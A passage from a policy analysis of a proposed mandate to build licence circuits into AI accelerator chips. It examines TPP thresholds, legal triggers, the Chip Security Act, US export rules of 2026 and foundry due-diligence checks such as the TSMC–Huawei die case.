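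Under the phrase "designed or marketed", coverage depends heavily on what the designer says. A hyperscaler's custom chip leaves little room for dispute because it is used only in data centres. But a start-up could call its chip a workstation part and then fill a large order from a cloud company. The export rule reduces this problem by disregarding the intended market for chips above 4,800 TPP, and a mandate could do the same.

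The November 2026 rule requires an export licence for chips going to data centres that supply large amounts of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. It makes a narrower distinction by exempting computing for "commercial recommender systems". Holland & Knight explain that these are tools that only rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, and that a company relying on the exemption must file a report.

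An exemption like this is tolerable in an export rule because the government can withdraw it. If a mandate let designers leave the licence circuit out of recommender chips, the government could not withdraw the exemption once the chips were in use. In an emergency, their owner would have a large stock of accelerators that nobody could stop, and might well try to train other models on them. It would be safer to put the circuit in every fast chip and let the signing authority approve exempt uses. This requires permissions that are specific to particular machines, which rules out Buterin's signature.

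Distinguishing training from inference (running finished models) poses the same difficulty. Holliday's hardware pause would still allow chips that run existing models, so a drafter following him would want to exempt inference chips. TPP does not distinguish the two uses, because both rely on the same multiply-accumulate operation. An exempt chip would therefore need a physical limit that makes training impractical, and its designer would have a strong incentive to make that limit as mild as possible.

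### Wafer-sized chips, separate dies and missing memory

Cerebras's wafer-sized chip is an extreme case for the density test. The largest square that fits on a standard 300-millimetre wafer covers 45,000 square millimetres. A chip of that size would need a TPP of more than 266,000 to reach a density of 5.92. But it would cross the main TPP threshold of 4,800, which has no density condition, at a density of only about 0.11. Any wafer-sized chip useful for AI would therefore almost certainly be covered.

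A wafer-sized chip causes problems for rules that count chips. A requirement for, say, 10,000 of Petrie's security blocks in every covered chip might be right for an H100 but far too low for a whole wafer. Quotas, inspection samples and the number of blocks should all scale with TPP.

An inference chip that keeps its data in memory on the processor die and has no high-bandwidth memory is equally simple to classify under TPP, because the formula does not include memory. It would escape a rule that covered only chips with high-bandwidth memory. It could also escape a rule modelled on the January 2026 policy towards China. That policy, published in the Federal Register, sets two limits, a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. (DRAM is the ordinary type of working memory, and high-bandwidth memory is a fast form of it.) The limits are a reasonable way to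 identify weaker chips that may receive more lenient treatment. But a mandate that covered only chips exceeding both limits would exempt a very fast processor with no DRAM.

Packages that combine several small dies are harder to classify. Four dies with a TPP of 1,500 each are individually below every threshold in 3A090, but together they make a chip with a TPP of 6,000, because the formula adds up all the processing units on the finished chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security worries that a foundry will make a die below the thresholds and an independent packager will later build it into a chip that exceeds them.

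Export controls only require the finished package to be classified before it ships. Under a mandate, the designer must build the licence circuit into the processor die before anyone knows for certain what the package will contain, because the packager cannot add anything to the die. One solution is to make the designer declare the largest package each die can join, and to apply the threshold to that package. A die with high-speed links to identical dies would then count as part of the largest possible assembly. Another solution is to let the packager add the separate guarantee processor that Petrie and colleagues proposed. This would suit packages that combine dies from several designers, but it relies on the packager.

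### Many small chips working together

A per-chip threshold does not catch chips that each fall just below it, however many there are. The November 2026 export rule therefore also sets a threshold for data centres. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that gives companies from China and the other listed countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total. National Law Review notes that the total can come from one site or from "linked data centers" that share their computing, so a company gains nothing by dividing 750 H100s between two buildings with a fast connection.

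The aggregate threshold still depends on how a chip is defined, because the licence requirement applies only to chips that 3A090 and its related categories cover. Shipping about 7,500 chips with a TPP just under 1,600 would not require this particular licence, even though their combined TPP would add up to the same 12 million.

A mandate could close the gap by requiring anyone who ran more than a certain total TPP, at one site or at linked sites, to use only chips with licence circuits, however slow each chip was. Makers of small chips could still sell them without the circuit for cars, cameras or office computers. The 12 million figure is about 0.05% of what Google DeepMind was using at the end of 2025. A limit several times higher would still cover every frontier developer while sparing most universities and ordinary businesses.

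The limit has to apply before the operator buys the chips. An inspector who finds 100,000 small chips without licensing circuits can order the owner to switch them off, but the mandate would then depend on the kind of ordinary legal order that its supporters wanted to improve on. Operators already have other reasons to avoid such a cluster. Matching 100,000 H100s would take about a million small chips, plus extra boards, cables and switches, and the chips would spend more of their time passing data to one another. A hyperscaler that designs its own network and software can handle these problems better than most operators.

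### RISC-V

An instruction set is the list of commands that a processor understands, such as "add these two numbers" or "fetch this value from memory". Most processor designers either license an instruction set from its owner or use one of their own. RISC-V is an instruction set that anyone may use without paying for a licence. That kind of licence is unrelated to the kind a chip-licensing mandate would require, so using RISC-V does not in itself exempt a chip from the mandate. Whether RISC-V weakens a mandate depends on where the law applies.

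The RISC-V instruction set is a document that specifies what each command does, but not how a circuit should carry it out. A core is a design for such a circuit. A company may keep its RISC-V core secret, sell it to customers, or publish it for anyone to copy. An accelerator is a complete chip. It may contain one RISC-V core to manage its other parts or hundreds to do the calculations, and it also needs memory, connections to other chips, and usually large blocks of arithmetic units.

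The TPP formula applies to the finished chip and has no term for the instruction set. Under an explanatory note in 3A090, the category includes graphics processors, TPUs, neural processors, accelerators and custom-built integrated circuits generally. If two chips both perform 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second, both have a TPP of 4,800, even if one uses RISC-V and the other a proprietary instruction set. Using many small RISC-V cores doesn't lower a chip's TPP, because the calculation adds the cores together. An accelerator with RISC-V cores from Tenstorrent, Meta or a Chinese design house would go through the same test as an H100.

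US export controls reach many foreign chips because their manufacture depends on American technology, software or tools. If a Chinese company designed an accelerator and had it made in China without any of these, the US could not in practice enforce a mandate on it, whether the chip used RISC-V or the company's own instruction set.

RISC-V would defeat a rule that ordered the owners of proprietary instruction sets to license them only to designers who include a licence circuit. Such a rule has some appeal because there are few owners and a designer has to deal with them early. But RISC-V has no owner who could refuse a licence, so a designer could avoid the condition by switching to it. Even without RISC-V, the rule would fail for custom accelerators whose maker writes all the software, because that company can invent a private instruction set.

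Putting the duty on suppliers of cores would not help much either. A core has no TPP until someone decides how many copies to put on a chip and what to put around them. The same small core could control a washing machine or, repeated several hundred times, form part of an accelerator. A supplier could build a licence circuit into every copy, but this would impose some cost on makers of ordinary products like washing machines. If the core's design is published, a chip designer could delete the circuit before sending the layout to the foundry.

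A government could go further and restrict RISC-V itself, for instance by forbidding its citizens to work on the standard or to share cores with certain countries. Free instruction sets and ready-made cores do make it cheaper to start a design house, and they give companies a substitute when proprietary suppliers turn them away, which is the case for a restriction. But the specification is already public and nobody can recall it, so a company shut out of future versions could keep using the current one. The restriction would mostly affect those who obeyed it, many of whom make chips with no role in AI, and it would not put a licence circuit in any chip.

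An open design can even help an inspector. If the processor that controls an accelerator is a published RISC-V core, the inspector can check the manufactured circuit against the public design for changes. But the rest of the accelerator, including the arithmetic units that a licence circuit has to block, may still be secret.

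## Chips that are never sold: choosing the event that triggers the duty

A TPU v7 and an H100 are both fast enough to count as covered chips, but a licensing mandate must also specify which event triggers a duty. Export controls mostly apply when a chip crosses a border or changes hands abroad. A chip that its designer runs domestically may never do either. Drafters could choose from at least five events: sale, export, manufacture, installation and operation.

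To compare them, suppose TSMC makes two identical TPU v7s in Taiwan. Google keeps both, sending one to its data centre in Iowa and the other to its data centre in Singapore.

### Two TPUs and five triggers

What a sale trigger covers depends on which sales count. Broadcom orders the TPUs from TSMC and sells them to Google, so a law that covered every sale would cover both chips and put the duty on Broadcom. Google could avoid this by ordering from TSMC directly and paying Broadcom only for design work. A law that covered only sales to outside customers would cover neither chip. It would also exclude TPUs that Google rents out through its cloud, because those customers buy computing time and Google keeps the hardware.

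Under an export trigger, the Singapore chip would need a licence circuit and the Iowa chip would not, although Google could train the same model on either. The Iowa chip enters the US as an import, so the trigger never applies to it. The Singapore chip may go straight from Taiwan without entering the US, but US controls still cover it because it is made using American technology. According to The National Law Review (2026), the Commerce Department kept that rule when it changed others in November 2026, and a foreign-made accelerator stays under US control even after it is built into a foreign-made server.

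Companies would also have a reason to keep their chips in the US. Much of the computing that nobody could switch off in an emergency would then be there, and other governments would be unlikely to accept that. Congress could add an import trigger to cover the Iowa chip, but it would not cover chips made in TSMC's Arizona factories.

Triggering the duty at manufacture covers both chips before anyone has to decide where they will go. The duty should start when the design house sends its final layout to the foundry, since nobody can add a circuit to a finished die. But this trigger gives the regulator no power over an operator that later disables the circuit, or over any chip made before the law. It also requires power over foreign foundries. The US has that power over TSMC, but not over a Chinese foundry that needs no American tools.

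With an installation trigger, the duty arises when someone mounts the chip in a data centre and connects it. Before using the chip, Google would have to show that it stops working without a permission. US law could impose this duty directly in Iowa, but in Singapore the duty would need either a local law or a condition that the US attached to the shipment. Because installation happens only once, this trigger misses chips already in place and circuits that someone disables afterwards, as a manufacture trigger does.

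An operation trigger makes it unlawful to run a covered chip without a current permission. The duty lasts as long as the chip is running, regardless of who designed it, whether it was sold or when it was made. But older chips have no licence circuit, so the law could only order their owners to switch them off or retire them by a set date.

| Trigger | Iowa chip | Singapore chip | Early enough to add a licence circuit? |
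|---|---|---|---|
| Sale | Only if Broadcom's sale to Google counts | Only if Broadcom's sale to Google counts | No |
| Export | No | Yes | No |
| Manufacture | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the duty starts with the order |
| Installation | Yes | Yes, with Singapore's help or an export condition | No |
| Operation | Yes | Yes, with Singapore's help or an export condition | No |

A designer that expects a check at a later stage will normally build the circuit in from the start. The last column matters when a designer ignores the law or makes a mistake, and the regulator finds a hundred thousand finished chips that can't be fixed.

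A mandate therefore probably needs two linked duties that apply whether or not a chip is sold or crosses a border. A design house would have to include a working licence circuit in any covered chip it ordered from a foundry, and an operator would need a current permission to run covered chips.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a US bill against chip smuggling, uses export as the trigger. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster were among the sponsors of a House version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports. By November the Senate had included the Act in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense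 bill* (2026).

The Act was not yet law on 4 December 2026. The journalist Maggie Eastland reported that day, citing people familiar with the negotiations, that congressional leaders had agreed to put it in the final defence package with minimal changes. Both chambers, which have passed a defence package every year for half a century, still had to pass this one.

Congress had not yet released the Act's final wording, but the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga drafted in late June, contains a full version. This version covers chips in category 3A090, computers that contain them, and "functionally equivalent or substantially similar items". It excludes chips not designed or marketed for data centres, ordinary central processors, and network switches that mainly route traffic. It would cover both a TPU v7 and an H100.

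Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered product that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism has to show reliably whether anyone has illegally diverted the product to a prohibited destination. Several kinds count:

- regular audits or inventories at the approved site;
- regular statements by a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another body the department considers reliable, confirming that it can account for all its chips;
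- location checks based on timed replies to a trusted server;
- other methods that the department finds convincing.

A company that chooses the second option must also certify that it keeps continuous and secure control over how its chips are run, repaired and disposed of.

The amendment also bars reading the Act as directing the department to require a kill switch, a geofence (region locking) or a location mechanism that needs physical changes to the hardware. It likewise bars reading the Act as directing the department to apply the rules to foundries that did not design the chip, or to any chip in the US.

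So the Act would put no duty on the Iowa chip, but the Singapore chip would need a security mechanism even though Google owned it throughout. Google could presumably meet that requirement by checking periodically that the chip was still in its rack, and it may already have the records. In 2025 Reuters reported, citing two people with direct knowledge of Google's operations, that the company tracked the location of its in-house AI chips for security. Google did not comment.

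Neither the self-certification route nor the kill-switch disclaimer was in the original bill. The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have required every covered product to have location verification before export. It would also have required the department to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which might have led to a remote off-switch. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a draft that left throttling (deliberately slowing a chip) to a later feasibility study.

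Both later provisions probably remained in the autumn of 2026. In mid-November, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) still listed company attestations among the permitted methods. Eastland's December article mentions "inventory monitoring" as an alternative to location tracking. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) notes that the Act would show where chips are but not disable diverted ones.

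The disclaimer states that the Act does not direct the department to require kill switches, but it does not ban the department from requiring them, and the amendment leaves the department's other legal powers intact. A licensing mandate, however, would require a hardware change meant to stop the chip, on chips in the US as well as abroad, which the Act does not require.

Self-certification is a sensible way to fight smuggling. Google wants to stop anyone from stealing a TPU and sending it to a Chinese buyer, so its own inventory is fairly good evidence that this has not happened. Under a pause, Google would have an incentive to misreport, because it would be reporting on whether it had stopped its own profitable work. Even a completely accurate inventory would not show whether the chips were training a model.

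### Whether chip makers can track their chips

The industry objected even to tracking. According to Newsroom America, in March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that supports the bill, replied that working prototypes already existed on Nvidia's H100, and quoted Nvidia as saying that software-based location checks were "technically feasible to develop". Trade associations wanted the technology validated at worldwide scale before the law required it. The center called this a Catch-22 because the associations also opposed the law that would bring about such a test.

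Foster, a Democrat from Illinois, says Nvidia took a different position in private. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that when he discussed the technical details with the company's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". His account is weak evidence by itself because he sponsors the bill, he says the representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm what he said.

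Nvidia's own actions are better evidence. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require some foreign cloud companies that specialise in AI to use it. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the tool verifies which chips a company has and where they are, so that the Commerce Department can audit them. Nvidia also plans to check customers' sites after delivery.

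Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors. That is enough to show that the idea works outside a laboratory, but it is only about 1 per cent of the 10 million Nvidia and AMD chips that Epoch counted by September 2025. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what happens to a customer that refuses.

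None of this shows whether a licence circuit is feasible. A licence circuit needs new silicon, whereas tracking uses software on existing chips. A false alarm in a licence circuit also stops a working data centre, while one in tracking leads to a phone call or an inspection.

Nvidia can impose its requirement because it can refuse a buyer's next order. Google could do the same with the outside customers that now receive its TPUs, but no one outside Google has that power over the TPUs in its own data centres. A mandate that relied on sellers to supervise buyers would therefore leave out most custom chips.

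Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced processor, and the processor would have to verify its licence before it could connect. This is an operation trigger, and it comes closer to a licensing mandate than any other idea from members of Congress covered here. How close depends on which chips the law covers and whether licences expire. Newsroom America describes the plan as covering "advanced GPUs", while Infobae's Spanish account refers to advanced processors. A law worded to cover only GPUs could miss the TPU. Neither account says whether the licence would expire. If the chip checks its licence only once, when it first connects, the government has no way to bring about a pause later.

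### Duties that begin after installation

The US already has one rule that can put a new duty on a chip that has been in the same rack for years. The Bureau of Industry and Security published it on 19 November 2026, with immediate effect. The rule addresses computing that Chinese companies rent from data centres in other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that these companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips in the mid-2020s, but it appeared they could rent time on them in places such as Malaysia.

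The chip supplier needs a licence if it knows that such rented access at a foreign data centre will exceed 12 million TPP, or about 325 TPU v7s. The limit applies to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran.

Suppose Google installs the Singapore chip among thousands of others and uses them for its own products. The data-centre rule requires nothing of Google. A year later, Google agrees to rent 500 of the chips to a Chinese company. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the bureau treats such a change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", even though the chips have not moved or changed owner. Google would need a licence before providing the service. An operator that already provided this much access when the rule took effect has 90 days,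 until 17 February 2027, to get one.

The duty falls on anyone who holds the hardware or is responsible for it, including an operator that had no part in importing it. Suppliers must ask the data centre about its customers and their owners. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the bureau presumes the supplier knows about the forbidden use. Holland & Knight point out that this extends to indirect customers, for example when a data centre rents computing power to a Singaporean firm that trains a model for a Chinese firm.

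A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use. It exempts recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the US, so Google can send the TPU to Singapore without a licence. In return, the supplier must send the bureau a monthly report listing the product's name, TPP, quantity and destination, and the companies involved. These reports are valuable for custom chips because their speed may be unpublished.

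The exception for US companies does not apply to the data-centre control. WilmerHale notes that a US company operating a data centre abroad needs a licence to serve restricted customers, like any other company.

| | Iowa chip | Singapore chip |
|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act, June 2026 text | No duty | Security mechanism, which may be Google's own inventory |
| Five-country licence | No duty | Exempt, with monthly reports |
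| Data-centre control | No duty | Licence if Google gives restricted companies more than 12 million TPP |

The data-centre control shows that a legal duty can apply when a chip is used, as it would under an operation trigger. But the "licence" here is a document from a government office. If Google rented out the chips without it, Google would be breaking the law, but the chips would keep running. The control also depends on who receives the computing, while a chip-licensing mandate would stop the chip for everyone in an emergency.

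It is unclear whether the bureau may regulate this use. It previously advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it clearer authority, but Congress has not passed it. Nvidia now says it wants a law that gives the rule explicit backing. Even if the bureau can regulate rented computing abroad, a mandate for data centres inside the US would almost certainly need a new statute, because using the Iowa chip involves no export.

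The bureau also says that its 2023 rules already covered some of the renting, and it advises companies that broke them to report themselves. Many companies had read those rules differently. A mandate triggered by operating a chip would have to be much clearer, because the chip would stop when its permission ran out, and companies would have no time to argue about what the law meant.

### Regulating the operators

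If operation is the trigger, the regulator deals with whoever runs the data centre. Few companies run very large fleets: Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, the largest AI developers, and a few specialist cloud companies. Fleets of that size are also hard to hide. Amazon's Trainium2 chips alone would need more than a gigawatt, and a company can't arrange that much electricity in secret. Host governments are starting to collect information on chips and power for their own reasons. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their graphics processor imports and power use.

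A rule that applies to operators covers all the chips they hold, whoever designed them. For Google, it would cover both TPUs and Nvidia chips, and it would still apply if Google switched to a new design house or design-service company. If the rule applied to sellers or designers instead, regulators would have to identify each new supplier.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 is a precedent, although it was never enforced. It would have let approved companies build data centres around the world under a single authorisation. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), these companies would have had to report to the bureau and keep at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the US and certain allied countries. The government would have set conditions for a company's whole fleet instead of approving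 each shipment. The November 2026 rule formally repealed the scheme.

Under the diffusion rule, a data centre could also have several operators. One company may own the building, another may own the computers, a third may provide security, and a fourth may rent the computing power. When Anthropic trains a model on TPUs in someone else's data centre, its engineers start the job but may not be able to supply permissions to the chips or cut the power. A mandate should put the main duty on the company that controls the machines' power and low-level software. The customer could have a second duty not to run jobs on machines without permission.

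Because the operators are visible, the chips may not need a licence circuit at all. A government that wanted a pause could order a few dozen companies to stop, and could send inspectors to their sites. It would not have to wait years for new hardware, and the order would apply to existing chips. For a single government dealing with companies that normally obey the law, this may well be the better plan.

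The licence circuit makes a difference when a government wants to exempt its own military or a favoured company, which was Buterin's main worry, or when an operator delays, goes to court or quietly keeps some machines running. In either case, a missing signature would stop the chips, provided the circuit worked and the authority did not sign for the favoured machines.

Self-policing by operators is much weaker than direct regulation. A company that stops a training run loses months of work and may fall behind a rival that does not stop. It can also decide in its own favour what counts as training, or which machines are too important to switch off. The operator of a shared data centre may not know whether its machines are being used for training. The Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026), written by a trade law firm, notes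 that work can move between connected sites and that intermediaries can hide who receives the computing.

Nvidia's statements about smuggling suggest that a company may judge evidence in its own favor when that evidence affects its business. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". The same article cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China within three months. In October 2026 the company still described known diversion as insignificant. An operator in a pause would have more money at stake than Nvidia did, and would be judging its own conduct rather than what happened to chips it had already sold.

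Periodic reports are also slow. Under the five-country exception, a supplier reports each month's shipments on the first business day of the next month. If operators reported their chip use on the same schedule during a pause, one could train for four weeks before the first report was due. Weekly permissions would at least limit the delay to a week.

A regulator can check what an operator declares against records from companies with different interests. The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department some of this power, by letting it keep a register of covered chips abroad, with their locations and users, and require information from anyone who designs, makes, sells or distributes them. A mandate could extend the register to chips in the US. If TSMC reported 100,000 TPUs for Google and Google declared 90,000 in its data centres, inspectors would know to look for the other 10,000.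 They could also check electricity bills, since machines that are supposed to be idle should draw little power.

These comparisons need reliable numbers from the start of the supply chain. The amendment would let the department ask manufacturers for information, but it would make a foundry responsible for the security mechanism only if the foundry had also designed the chip. A licensing mandate has to require more of foundries, because an accurate count of TPUs doesn't show how many contain a licence circuit.

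## What foundries and packagers can check

Google can design an accelerator without Nvidia, and it can replace Broadcom with Marvell, but it can't make an advanced chip without a foundry. This is the main argument for placing a duty on foundries. A law that forbade them from making a covered chip without a licence circuit would apply to merchant, custom and start-ups' chips alike. It would also take effect while the designer could still change the design.

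The argument assumes that few foundries can make such chips, that these foundries can recognise an AI chip, and that they can tell whether it contains a working licence circuit. Each assumption is weaker than the one before it.

### How many companies a regulator would supervise

There are few foundries outside China. In its January 2025 due-diligence rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that only a small number of foundries can make chips above its thresholds, so it required them to report on the much larger number of designers they work with.

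The number of foundries involved depends on how old a manufacturing process the law covers. At 5 nanometres and below, the foundries outside China are essentially TSMC, Samsung and Intel. The January 2025 rule starts at 16/14 nanometres, an older process that GlobalFoundries and UMC can also use.

The bureau's list of approved packagers has 24 names, including all five of those foundries. A duty to check the finished package would therefore apply to several times as many companies as a duty to check the die.

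China is the large exception, because no US law would make a Chinese foundry check for a licence circuit. Huawei had only about 4 per cent of the computing power in Epoch's 2025 count, so a duty on foundries elsewhere would have covered most of the world's AI chips, including some of Huawei's that TSMC had made.

### The Huawei chips that TSMC made

TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since September 2020, when US rules cut Huawei off from foundries that use American technology. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian chip-analysis company, took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B accelerator and found a processor die made by TSMC. TSMC notified the US government.

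The die matched one that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to Bitmain, which sells bitcoin-mining machines. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo. Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei and said it had sent TSMC a detailed report to show this.

CSIS, citing government officials, reported in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million of the dies, enough for about a million of Huawei's later Ascend 910C chips, which contain two dies each. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, estimated nearly three million. Epoch counts about 1.1 million Ascend chips of all kinds by September 2025, so these dies may account for a large part of Huawei's total.

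In November 2024, according to Reuters, the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. In January 2025, it added Sophgo to its list of restricted parties. In April, Reuters reported that the department was investigating TSMC and that the company could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. Fines under the export rules can reach twice the value of the transactions that broke them. TSMC said it was cooperating.

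TSMC had the complete layout of these dies the whole time, but this evidently did not lead it to discover the chips' real destination before an outside company, TechInsights, examined a finished product. TechInsights could do this because Huawei sells Ascend chips. It could not have bought one of Google's data-centre TPUs in the same way in 2024.

### The presumption of January 2025

When TSMC was making these dies, foundries relied heavily on what customers told them. In October 2023 the bureau had added a "red flag" for any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, but it did not cover smaller chips. A foundry that received a red-flag order had to ask about the buyer, the use and the destination, whatever the customer claimed about the chip's speed. If the answers did not resolve the concern, the foundry was supposed to ask the bureau for guidance or apply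 for a licence.

The January 2025 rule, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) calls the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, reversed the burden of proof. It applies to every logic chip that is made on a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process or has non-planar transistors. When a foundry or packager exports such a chip, it must presume that the chip belongs to 3A090.a, the category for the fastest processors, and that the designer intends it for data centres. The company must meet all the licence requirements for that category unless it can overcome the presumption.

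The original rule offered three ways to do this:

| Who provides the evidence | What the evidence must show |
|---|---|
| An approved or authorised designer | The chip's TPP and performance density are too low for 3A090.a |
| The foundry, if it packages the chip itself outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo | The finished package is below the transistor limit |
| An approved packager | The finished package is below the transistor limit |

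The transistor limit is 30 billion. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, it rises to 35 billion for exports completed in 2027 and to 40 billion for those completed in 2029 or later. The rule as first printed gives no higher limit for 2028, presumably by mistake.

The bureau chose criteria that manufacturers can verify. A foundry knows which process it uses and the size of each die, and the packager knows how many dies go into the package. Together they can work out a transistor count without relying on the customer. A foundry that also does the packaging has all this information.

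Foundries don't need to check the transistor count for most orders. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are all approved designers, as are Broadcom, Marvell and MediaTek, so TSMC can accept a data sheet from any of them to show that a chip is too slow to fall under 3A090.a. This is reasonable in a rule against smuggling, because Alphabet has little reason to help a Chinese buyer get restricted chips. Under a licensing mandate, however, it would let the companies with the largest custom chip programmes decide for themselves which of their chips need a licence circuit.

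Like other export rules, the presumption also doesn't cover chips that never leave the US, such as a TPU that TSMC makes in Arizona and Google installs in Iowa after a US company packages it. To cover those chips, a mandate would have to make the same check a condition of manufacture.

### Counting transistors by area

The rule's formula for each die is:

Approximated transistor count = transistor density × die area

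Transistor density is the number of transistors that a process can fit into a square millimetre. It is a property of the process, so the foundry does not need to examine the customer's design. A package's transistor count is the sum of the counts for all its logic dies made on a 16/14-nanometre or more advanced process, or with non-planar transistors.

WikiChip, a reference site on semiconductors, estimates that TSMC's 5-nanometre process fits about 171 million transistors into a square millimetre. At that density, 30 billion transistors take up about 175 square millimetres, a die about 13 millimetres on each side. WikiChip's estimate for TSMC's 16-nanometre process is 28.9 million per square millimetre, so the same number of transistors would need about 1,040 square millimetres. That is too large for a single die, because a standard lithography machine can print at most 26 by 33 millimetres,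 or 858 square millimetres, in one exposure.

| TSMC process | Density (millions per mm²) | Die area at 30 billion | Count for the largest die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nm | 171 | 175 mm² | 147 billion |
| 7 nm | 91 | 330 mm² | 78 billion |
| 16 nm | 28.9 | 1,040 mm² | 25 billion |

An ordinary single die made at 16 nanometres therefore always stays below the limit. Two in one package may exceed it, since two dies of 600 square millimetres each have about 35 billion transistors in total. Counting the transistors in all of a package's dies together stops a designer from avoiding the limit by dividing a large chip into pieces and having a packager rejoin them. A designer can still leave the pieces in separate packages and connect them on a circuit board.

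The formula usually overestimates the transistor count, because real designs are less dense than the process allows. An H100 has 80 billion transistors on an 814-square-millimetre die, or about 98 million per square millimetre. Its process is a variant of TSMC's 5-nanometre generation, and at 171 million per square millimetre the formula would give 139 billion.

The Bureau of Industry and Security accepts this error because overcounting is the safer mistake. If even the inflated count is below the limit, the foundry need not check further. In borderline cases, the foundry or packager may use standard design-verification software to estimate the number from the GDS file, which describes the shapes on each layer of the chip. For a 5-nanometre die of 250 square millimetres, the formula gives 43 billion transistors, but the actual number would be only about 25 billion if the die's density was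 similar to an H100's.

Even an accurate transistor count is an imperfect guide to a chip's speed. At the H100's ratio of transistors to performance, a chip with just under 30 billion transistors would have a TPP of almost 6,000, above the 4,800 threshold for 3A090.a. The packager's attestation would overcome the presumption for such a chip, even though its speed would make it a controlled chip. The bureau, however, considers it very unlikely that a chip below the 30-billion limit is an advanced AI chip.

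A mandate that started at 1,600 TPP would need a much lower limit. At the same ratio, 1,600 TPP corresponds to about 8 billion transistors, which fit on a 5-nanometre die of only 47 square millimetres. Many phone and laptop processors have more transistors than that, so the limit would also delay many harmless orders.

### The November 2026 changes

The transistor count also doesn't show who the customer is. National Law Review explains that, besides renting computing power abroad or having chips smuggled in, a Chinese company could design its own chips and order them from a foundry outside China. The presumption, which the new rule tightened, is meant to prevent such orders.

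According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the change gives designers in places where advanced chips need an export licence fewer ways to overcome the presumption. The stated aim is to give the US government oversight of companies from certain countries that use advanced factories in other countries.

According to the National Law Review, a transistor count from the foundry or an approved packager no longer overcomes the presumption for these designers if they are located in, or have an ultimate parent headquartered in, either of two groups of countries. The first is countries to which US export rules already restricted sales, including China and Russia. The second is Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Foundries and packagers have to check the designer's location and its parent's headquarters separately,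 because either can trigger the restriction.

Suppose an independent start-up in Singapore designs a 5-nanometre car chip with 10 billion transistors. Before the change, TSMC could package the chip, attest that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors and ship it without treating it as a data-centre chip. Now TSMC has to treat it as a data-centre chip regardless of its transistor count, unless the start-up gets the required status as a designer.

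The rule also requires a foundry or packager to get a licence to export a 3A090.a chip anywhere in the world if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorised. A shipment from Taiwan to Germany can therefore need a US licence.

The Korean electronics newspaper ETNews examined the likely effect on Korean industry in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (2026) and said that the main users of the two transistor-count routes were small and medium-sized design houses without approved status. The change is meant to stop Chinese investors from setting up a company in South-East Asia, splitting a design into chips below the limit and ordering them from foundries in Korea or Taiwan.

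Samsung is exposed both as a foundry and as an approved packager. Five other Korean companies are on the packager list: Doosan Tesna, LB Semicon, Nepes, SFA Semicon and Steco. ETNews reports fears that they will suffer because they have lost a quick way to ship chips for customers in the affected countries. It published the article the day after the rule's release, too early for evidence of lost orders. The damage will depend on how many of their customers are in those countries and how quickly the bureau approves them.

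The licence requirement tied to the designer is the most useful part for someone drafting a mandate. It makes a foundry's right to ship a chip depend on the design house, regardless of where the chip is going. A mandate could use the same legal structure but make shipment depend on whether the chip contains a certified licence circuit.

### Finding a licence circuit in the layout

This check would be easier in one respect than the one TSMC failed to make with Sophgo's order. An export rule fails if the foundry is wrong about who will receive the chips. A working licence circuit would stop unlicensed chips from running wherever they ended up. The foundry would therefore not need to know whether they were going to Huawei, but it would need to know much more about what was inside the die.

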